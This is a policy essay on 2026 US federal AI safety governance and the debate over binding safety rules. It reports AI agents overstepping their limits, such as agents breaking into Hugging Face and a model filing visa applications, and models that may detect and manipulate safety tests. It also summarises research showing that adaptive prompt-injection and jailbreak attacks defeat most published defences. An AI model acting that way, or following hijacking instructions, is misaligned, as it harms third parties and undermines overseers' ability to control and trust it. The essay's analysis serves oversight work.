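In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light federal law that would override existing and future state AI laws. OpenAI offered its own plan, in which Congress would first copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) calls this "reverse federalism". The federal requirements would depend heavily on which version Congress copied, since only Illinois requires audits and the deadlines for reporting incidents differ. According to Shah's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements on 9 September. Congress has not passed any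 such requirements.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the federal testing centre, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate models before release. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The administration briefly considered stricter rules. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then spoke of an order that would allow the public release of such models only after "they've been proven safe". Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June, only invites companies to give the government early access.

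Officials had until 1 August to decide which "covered frontier models" the invitation applies to. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the White House later said they had finished on time, but it did not disclose what the framework contains or who reviewed it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the government tests these models, or whether its testers adapt their attacks to each one.

CAISI also has little money for the work. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in a Slovenian newspaper, puts its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

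The government used binding powers once that summer, when it issued an export control directive on 12 June that barred people who aren't US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export law lets officials act quickly, but it governs who may use a model, not how well the model resists attack.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding".

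Under the Accord, each company promised to monitor what its models can do, set up an internal team to do so, work with independent auditors and have an independent committee oversee the team, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The Accord covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended behaviour by models. Delo points out that it neither requires companies to notify a regulator nor sets deadlines for reporting incidents.

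The companies agreed to a set of dates at a meeting on 3 December. The White House published them, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported them. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce controls by 31 December 2026, including controls to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Each company is also to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date.

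A control on unexpected access could catch an agent hijacked by a hidden instruction as well as one that oversteps its limits on its own. But the published terms set no maximum attack success rate for models, and each company hires its own auditor. Illinois will be able to fine a company that skips its compulsory audit, while a company that ignores the Accord mainly risks embarrassment and the displeasure of a government that is also a large customer.

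### Guidance for agents that go astray

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets them out. Under these practices, organisations should give agents as little access as possible, run them on single-use infrastructure, and route network traffic through a monitored gateway to approved destinations. They should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and be able to stop an agent quickly. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence, find the root cause and strengthen the controls before resuming.

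The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. An incident can count even if nobody outside the company is harmed. Hoefer thinks the visa applications that an Anthropic model filed would probably count, although they fell outside SB 53. The guidance also covers near misses, and companies can share information about both with the three agencies.

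This definition mostly excludes adversarial attacks. If a hidden instruction makes an email assistant forward private mail, the guidance treats the assistant as having followed an instruction, even though an attacker wrote it. The agencies have good reason to separate deceived agents from agents that ignore their limits, since the two may need different remedies. In the first hours after a leak, however, engineers may not know which kind of failure occurred. They need complete logs to find out, and limiting what an agent can access reduces the damage in both cases.

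### The demand to disclose

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

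Five days later, after Anthropic had told the State Department about the visa applications, the group said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in Axios, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. According to Aydogan's (2026) summary, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the group called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step but specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

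News reports of the statement don't mention a law that would make it binding. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said on 17 October that the visa applications were one reason the group was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that reporting was not yet mandatory. A company might comply anyway, because the government buys AI, controls its export and can open investigations.

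*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, but it did not discuss new laws or rules.

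Michael is responsible for designing the reporting system, which is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It would therefore cover some adversarial attacks that the October guidance leaves out. He will have to decide which jailbreaks must be reported, because a duty to report them all would produce too many reports, as would a duty to report every near miss.

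On 12 November Michael told the group about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. He does not appear to have published any standards by early December, so companies still don't know what they would have to report, to whom or how quickly.

The November meeting also produced a promise of leniency, though accounts differ on who would benefit. A Bloomberg report, relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, described a request that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. His version seems more reliable because he quotes the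 group's wording, which refers to organisations that until recently had reasonable protections. Under that version, the relief would have helped Hugging Face in July but not OpenAI.

### Senator Warner's bill

The bill that deals most directly with adversarial attacks is the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed in July. It defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit to subvert a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability without authorisation. The techniques it lists include data poisoning, evasion, model theft and attacks on a system's safeguards, which would cover jailbreaks. The definition also covers the attacks described in NIST's AI 100-2, so the bill would give some legal force to a taxonomy that now has none.

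This definition would mainly affect public databases of software flaws. NIST and CISA would have 180 days to start adapting those databases to AI vulnerabilities. A company that rents a language model could then look up the model's known weaknesses, as it can for ordinary software. Some AI weaknesses don't fit well in such a database, because a prompt injection can be worded in endless ways and have no patch. The bill would require both agencies to identify such cases and develop other procedures for them.

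A separate part of the bill covers testing. A provider would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before releasing it. The bill defines frontier models by how well they perform, or could perform after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It uses no computing threshold, which would partly address Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models. A new board of officials and outside experts would work out how to measure this performance.

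A provider that denied access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's security guidance. Over a year that comes to

365 × $100,000 = $36.5 million,

or about 0.18% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The company would first have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access.

The bill makes the guidance explicitly voluntary. Even if the NSA's testers hijacked the model in four out of five attempts, the company could still release it after the 21 days. The bill also does not require the company to run any attacks itself. It improves on the current agreements because no developer could refuse access and the government's testers would have the weights, which makes it easier to design attacks for a particular model.

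Incident reports would remain voluntary. The bill's definition of a safety incident includes near misses, since it covers any event that materially increases the risk of endangering life, health, property or the environment. NIST would review the reports and publish anonymised entries in a database.

### Shutdown, evaluation and audits

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, presented the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down models it considers too dangerous (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). It would apply to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They would have to report serious incidents and keep the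 technical ability to carry out such an order. No federal rule currently requires them to have that ability.

The department could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. An agent acting on an attacker's hidden instructions might fit that description. Like the shutdown duty in SB 1047, an order could not reach copies that people have already downloaded. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contain no shutdown duty, according to CSIS.

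Other proposals would require evaluation before release. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum. Tam adds that some bipartisan proposals include independent audits.

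None of these bills had become law by late November 2026, and Delo describes federal legislation on incident reporting and on oversight of advanced models as stalled. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then, and it will start again in committee.

### Duties through defence contracts

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, comes closer to a binding federal rule on adversarial attacks. It requires the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for its own AI systems that addresses threats such as prompt injection, jailbreaks and tampering with models. The Pentagon must also develop a security framework for companies that supply it with AI and write the framework's requirements into its contracts.

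These provisions could influence commercial products, because the large developers sell similar models to the military and to other customers. But they don't apply to companies without a defence contract, and a customer can't enforce them if her AI assistant leaks her emails.

### What existing agencies can do

Kupor wants to hold developers to existing laws. The Super Intelligence Force plans to work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Legal experts quoted in the article doubt that this will be easy, because the laws on hacking and product liability were not written with AI models in mind. The main federal hacking statute, for example, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. If an AI agent breaks into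 a system without being told to, prosecutors may not find anyone who intended it.

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that it will coordinate criminal and civil cases, focusing on foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. The new task force also absorbs the one Bondi set up in January to challenge state laws. The same officials may therefore pursue AI companies for unlawful conduct while trying to remove state duties those companies dislike.

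The FTC has the broadest powers over ordinary AI products. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency can demand documents and testimony, and it enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in almost every industry. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted that careless cybersecurity can meet this test. The case was against the Wyndham hotel group, after hackers stole its customers' payment details.

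If the maker of the email assistant advertised it as safe from hidden instructions, even though its own red-teamers' attacks succeeded four times in five, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive without waiting for a leak. It could treat a broken public promise under the White House Accord the same way, if the promise mattered to customers. If the company had promised nothing, the FTC would have to prove unfairness, and the company would reply that every language model has this weakness.

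The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of this general ban. It first obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Such an order can impose a security programme and regular outside assessments for up to 20 years, which is more than any federal rule now requires of AI developers in general. But the order binds only the company it names, and the FTC's leaders decide which cases to bring. Ferguson, who heads the agency, also helps lead the group negotiating voluntary standards with the companies under investigation.

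## The arguments for and against binding safety requirements

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked Congress for a law that would let regulators have the most advanced AI models tested and block dangerous ones. President Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American companies and let China catch up. Both positions draw on older arguments about who should bear the risks of a new technology and how much legislators can know about it. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on several of these arguments.

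### Harm to outsiders, and whether lawsuits are enough

The maker of an email assistant gains from selling it early, and its customers chose to use it, but the people who write to those customers never agreed to let a hijacked assistant forward their emails. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents harmed a company that had nothing to do with the tests.

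Opponents of new rules reply that courts already make companies pay for harm to third parties. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), a draft bill for the US Congress, says tort law, which lets injured people sue, is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to fast-changing AI.

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their own risks than officials do. Liability works much less well when a company could do more damage than it can pay for.

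Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion,

but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is

0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million.

If a company can pay at most $20 million in damages, for example, the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to spend only up to that amount on removing a risk that costs society $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers would have to price a risk that nobody has measured.

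The case for liability is much stronger for smaller harms, such as a leaked mailbox, provided the victim finds out. A legislature can also combine liability with binding safety requirements. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would be liable even if they had followed every safety rule, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### What developers know

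*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* compares AI with industries that regulators can examine more closely. Aviation regulators can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. AI regulators have often been caught off guard, and early drafts of the EU AI Act left out general-purpose models.

But officials who know less than the engineers may also write bad rules. Ziosi and her co-authors describe this as an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench policies that don't work and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. The knowledge gap is a better argument for requiring reporting and outside testing than for detailed technical instructions. Developers don't always know what their models are doing either, as Anthropic's late discovery of the false police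 tip showed, so a duty to test or keep logs can produce information that nobody has yet.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company that slows down for safety may lose customers and staff to companies that don't. If so, voluntary promises should weaken as competition increases. Anthropic's best-known promise is a good test of this prediction.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to introducing stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons. It also committed to pausing development and release if the safeguards weren't ready in time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic issued a new version of its policy without the commitment to pause.

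Anthropic's main justification for easing its safety restrictions was competition. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

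Some invented numbers show the difficulty. If five developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%.

If one developer stops, the chance falls to

1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 3.9%.

That developer has given up its business to remove about a fifth of the risk. A rule that bound all five developers could remove far more without putting any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

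Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to political hostility to regulation and to tests that couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the safeguards planned for later models might also have been impossible for one company to build. The new policy acknowledged that a forced choice between pausing and falling behind competitors "has not yet arisen".

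Anthropic's old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent protection. Yet one commenter in a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company.

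Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had but weakened its promises about future ones. For example, its promise to protect model weights from theft by foreign states became a recommendation to the whole industry. This suggests that competition mainly leads companies to weaken promises they have not yet had to fulfil.

Nine months later, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model anyway, from November to January, to protect the weights better and make the model follow people's intentions more reliably. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Supporters of voluntary action can fairly cite this as a case of restraint that investors didn't punish.

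But Anthropic itself chose the length of the delay and can change its mind. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on that model's successors. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much longer the company would wait if its competitors had to wait too.

Laws can weaken under competitive pressure too. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly to make Europe more competitive, and New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten before it took effect. But a legislature has to change a law in public, and the change applies to every company at once.

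### Aircraft and medicines

Makers of new airliners and medicines must show that their products are safe before selling them, rather than only face lawsuits afterward. The United States has required this for medicines since 1938, after a poisonous "elixir" killed more than 100 people. Aviation authorities require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours.

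A medicine is a fixed substance with a stated use, while developers keep changing their AI models and customers find new uses for them. Engineers can estimate how often a bolt will break, but failure rates are harder to estimate for AI models because attackers look for weaknesses.

Approval before sale also has drawbacks. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that stricter American drug rules had cut the number of new medicines by more than half, though other researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. How well an approval system works also depends on the people who run it. The US aviation regulator left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's staff, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

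The comparison with aviation is still useful. Engineers install independent systems so that no single failure brings the aircraft down, rather than counting test flights to prove a failure rate of one in a billion. Requiring a person's approval before an AI agent can make a payment applies the same principle of independent safeguards.

### How well models resist attack

Opponents of binding rules argue that the science of AI safety is too young to write into law. Recent research on adversarial attacks gives their argument a good deal of support.

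*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tuned its attacks to each defence instead of reusing a fixed list. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

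In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection in agents. Their attacks defeated all eight, with success rates consistently above 50%.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) examines why ordinary tests can miss such weaknesses. In its 21 scenarios, an AI attacker sees the defending model's responses and changes its approach over several rounds. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, so a regulator who tested only first attempts would have approved every model in the study.

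Results for narrower safeguards are more encouraging. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) designed to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a public contest soon afterwards, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found jailbreaks for every system it had tested. But while its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, they needed more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

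Automation may be making testing cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties (paid contests for outsiders) that it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic concluded that the system had met the company's goal of finding at least as much as the outsiders did collectively. Because Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, the finding needs an independent check.

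These figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that developers can make some kinds of misuse slow and expensive but can't guarantee that a model will resist a determined attacker. A filter for weapons knowledge has a fairly clear target, but a hidden instruction to forward an email is harder to filter because users often want emails forwarded.

### Whether a law can demand what nobody can deliver

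Suppose a law banned any agent that attackers could hijack in more than 1% of attempts. If testers adapted their attacks to each agent's defenses, few if any assistants that read strangers' emails would pass, so the law would effectively ban these products. A legislature might well want such a ban for agents that control power stations, but probably not for every email assistant.

Laws have sometimes required technology that wasn't ready. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years. Officials and legislators postponed the deadlines several times, but from 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. The comparison with AI is limited because attackers, unlike exhaust fumes, adapt to defenses. A developer that cut the success rate of today's attacks to 1% might see the rate return to 50% after someone discovers a new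 one.

French lawyers distinguish between a duty to achieve a result and a duty to take proper steps. A courier has to deliver the parcel, while a surgeon has to operate with care but doesn't have to cure the patient. For AI, a duty to achieve a result can cover either the model's resistance to attacks or the damage from a successful attack.

| Duty | What the email assistant's maker must do | How it can fail |
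|---|---|---|
| Follow a process | Have skilled testers adapt attacks to the product, and respond to what they find | The maker does all this and still sells a weak product |
| Achieve a level of resistance | Keep the attack success rate below 1% | Nobody can meet the level, or the maker chooses easy attacks |
| Limit the damage | Make sure that no message leaves without the owner's approval | Owners approve messages without reading them |

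Article 9 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require companies to follow a process. Companies can comply today, and authorities can check their records, but the example of 300 attempts shows that following a process may prove little. The law can make the process more demanding by specifying who attacks the system and for how long. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by suggesting at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

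A law could also measure resistance by effort. It might require a skilled team to fail for 40 hours. If successful attacks come at random but at a steady average rate of one every 7 hours, the chance that a model survives is

e^(−40/7) ≈ 0.3%.

If the team needs 400 hours on average, the chance is

e^(−40/400) ≈ 90%.

Such a test would separate weak models from stronger ones fairly well, but it would not show that the stronger models are safe, because attackers with 4,000 hours would almost certainly break them.

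The duty to limit damage is the easiest of the three to justify now, because complying with it doesn't require solving prompt injection. A bank could cap how much an agent may transfer, and an employer could block an agent from opening personnel files. Such limits make agents less convenient, since people buy them to avoid having to approve each step. They also do little against a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon, because the damage begins once the user has read the instructions.

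Rules that depend on a model's abilities are also hard to apply when tests can't establish how dangerous the model is. Anthropic found that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. In unclear cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A law could require the same, though developers would then sometimes pay for protection that a model didn't need.

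Gardhouse and colleagues add that the EU AI Act assumes a system's risks stay relatively stable after release. An agent that gains new tools every month doesn't fit that assumption, so a process duty would have to last as long as the agent is in use.

The feasibility objection is strong against a general rule that models must withstand every attack, but much weaker against duties to test with adapted attacks, disclose the results and limit what a hijacked agent can access, because companies can already do all three.

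### Tests that companies learn to pass

A fixed test gives companies a reason to prepare for the test instead of the danger. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

AI developers may be able to pass safety tests without cheating, by training a model on questions that resemble the official ones, as China's question banks allow. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", so it won't guarantee that it can keep showing its models are safe from sabotage.

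Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where the company's software didn't detect a test. AI regulators could similarly make their tests harder to anticipate by keeping some secret, changing them often and letting testers adapt. The drawback is that companies couldn't know in advance exactly what they had to pass.

### What the rules cost

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs would equal about 5% to 9% of the system's value.

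Setting up a quality-management system from scratch costs much more. The study behind the Commission's estimates put the cost at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. The set-up alone would cost 19% to 33% of a year's turnover for a company with a turnover of €1 million, and about 0.02% to 0.03% for one with €1 billion. These figures date from before chatbots were common and don't include the cost of weeks of work by expert attackers.

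Paperwork matters less for the largest developers. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have taken 5,000 hours a year across the whole industry. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $750,000. Delay can cost far more. If a company takes in $20 billion a year and a new model would raise this by 10%, holding the model back for 21 days costs

$20 billion × 10% × 21/365 ≈ $115 million

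in lost revenue. The 10% is a guess, and some customers would only buy later, but the result shows why companies often resist waiting periods more than forms.

The fixed costs of compliance favour large companies, so suspicion is reasonable when one of them asks for rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) notes that Amodei wants his proposals to bind all frontier developers and that they have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The American state laws partly address the concern about costs by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from most duties, which leaves Anthropic covered but spares most of its smaller rivals.

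Developers of open models can't control downloaded copies, and users can train the safeguards away. A strict duty to keep safeguards working would therefore in practice ban publication of the models it covered, even if small companies were exempt. Supporters of open models object that this would remove a tool for independent research and a check on a few dominant companies. Supporters of strict rules answer that a company can't withdraw a published model if it turns out to be dangerous. A lighter rule would require an assessment before publication and hold the developer responsible only for what it could have known at the time.

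### What computing power measures

Legislators use computing power to decide which models to cover because developers can calculate it before training ends. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that its relationship to risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated the same year that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model needed 10^26 operations, developers could match it with

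10^26 / 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25.

The new model would be just as capable but fall well below the American threshold. Computing power is also a very poor measure of how easily someone could hijack an email assistant.

Defenders of thresholds mostly treat them as a first filter. A law can use computing power to decide who must run tests, and the test results to decide what happens next. The EU's rules aren't limited to models above its threshold, and CSIS finds that they cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law.

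### Whether development would move abroad

InfoCom reports that Trump argues for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If an American company trained two major models a year and lost the full 60 to 90 days of Amodei's proposed waiting period each time, it would fall behind by four to six months a year, which would erase a six-month lead in 12 to 18 months.

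That is close to a worst case, because engineers could do other work while they waited, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too. Amodei also wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop Chinese users from accessing data centres remotely. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that any practical plan to slow AI progress needs some policy on China. The objection is therefore serious for rules that slow development, but weak against a duty to report a break-in.

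Companies can't always avoid safety requirements by moving, because a law can cover products sold in a place wherever their developers are based, as the EU AI Act does for models sold in the EU. Companies can still withhold products from the EU. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next model for text and images there because it found the rules unpredictable. Europeans then get the product later or not at all, but the company doesn't necessarily move its research.

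### When finding a problem creates a duty

A company that looks hard for dangerous behaviour will find more of it than one that doesn't, and may then have more to report. Williams and Freund describe the same problem in Anthropic's old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

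Voluntary reporting has this fault too, because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. A compulsory minimum would at least require the silent companies to look for problems.

Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, has collected their confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if she reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

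### Disclosure, safety cases and licences

Most serious proposals fall between leaving companies alone and requiring approval for every product. Ziosi and her co-authors would start with disclosure, which is cheap and easy to reverse. But SB 53 doesn't specify what evidence would justify going beyond disclosure, so a legislature could keep collecting reports indefinitely.

Safety cases require more of the developer, and the UN's new rules on automated driving also rely on them. Anthropic's policy recommends something close to a safety case for the whole industry, in which the developer of a model that reaches a certain level of ability makes a "strong argument" that the model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should include a case that the model's safeguards are hard to jailbreak reliably. Anthropic thinks third parties should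 ideally decide who must make such arguments and which ones are good enough, without creating unnecessary work for smaller developers.

The method can change as attacks change, and it puts the burden of proof on the company. But it depends on competent reviewers, who could reject a case built on 300 published jailbreaks that a less competent reviewer might accept because it was long and well written.

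Under a licensing system, a regulator can refuse to approve a model. OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. Anthropic's draft bill would give the government a narrower power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Model evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

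The outline in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would cover training and internal use as well as public release. It would also place evaluators inside companies and give them the same access as employees. Amodei argues that a complete pause would be neither feasible nor desirable.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would let private evaluators gradually take over some of the work, but only with government approval. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI says the government must always keep the power to act if the evaluators fail. ARI (2026) also claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases based on criteria it hasn't specified. If so, the United States has some of the effects of licensing without published rules that a company could follow or challenge.

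Compulsory testing depends on having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing centre, in which developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore delay few releases. The institute thinks government testers could be faster than a new private industry because there are only about five leading laboratories to cover.

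In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) suggests that governments start by registering frontier models and AI agents, and by creating markets in which private regulators compete under public supervision. Registration alone wouldn't make an agent harder to hijack, but it would help investigators find out who runs it.

CSIS found that the most demanding American state bills failed, while those closer to existing industry practice passed. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement from both.

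### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts, such as how quickly defences will improve, how well laboratory tests predict real misuse, how much delay a rule would cause and how soon foreign rivals would catch up. The answers may also differ between systems, so someone could reasonably believe that filters for weapons knowledge are ready for regulation but defences against prompt injection aren't.

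Other disputes would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose all sides agreed that a model had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and would bring a useful medicine to patients a year earlier. They would still have to decide how to weigh the patients against the possible victims, and whether a company may impose that risk on people who never agreed to it. They might also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear, and how much the freedom to publish a model is worth.

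Amodei and his critics in Congress disagree about both the facts and how much risk to accept. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei believes that developers can build powerful AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Better evidence about whether this is possible could change his mind or his critics'. He also thinks that AI's benefits, and the danger of authoritarian states building it first, justify accepting some risk, but a legislator who shared all his forecasts could still disagree and vote for the ban.
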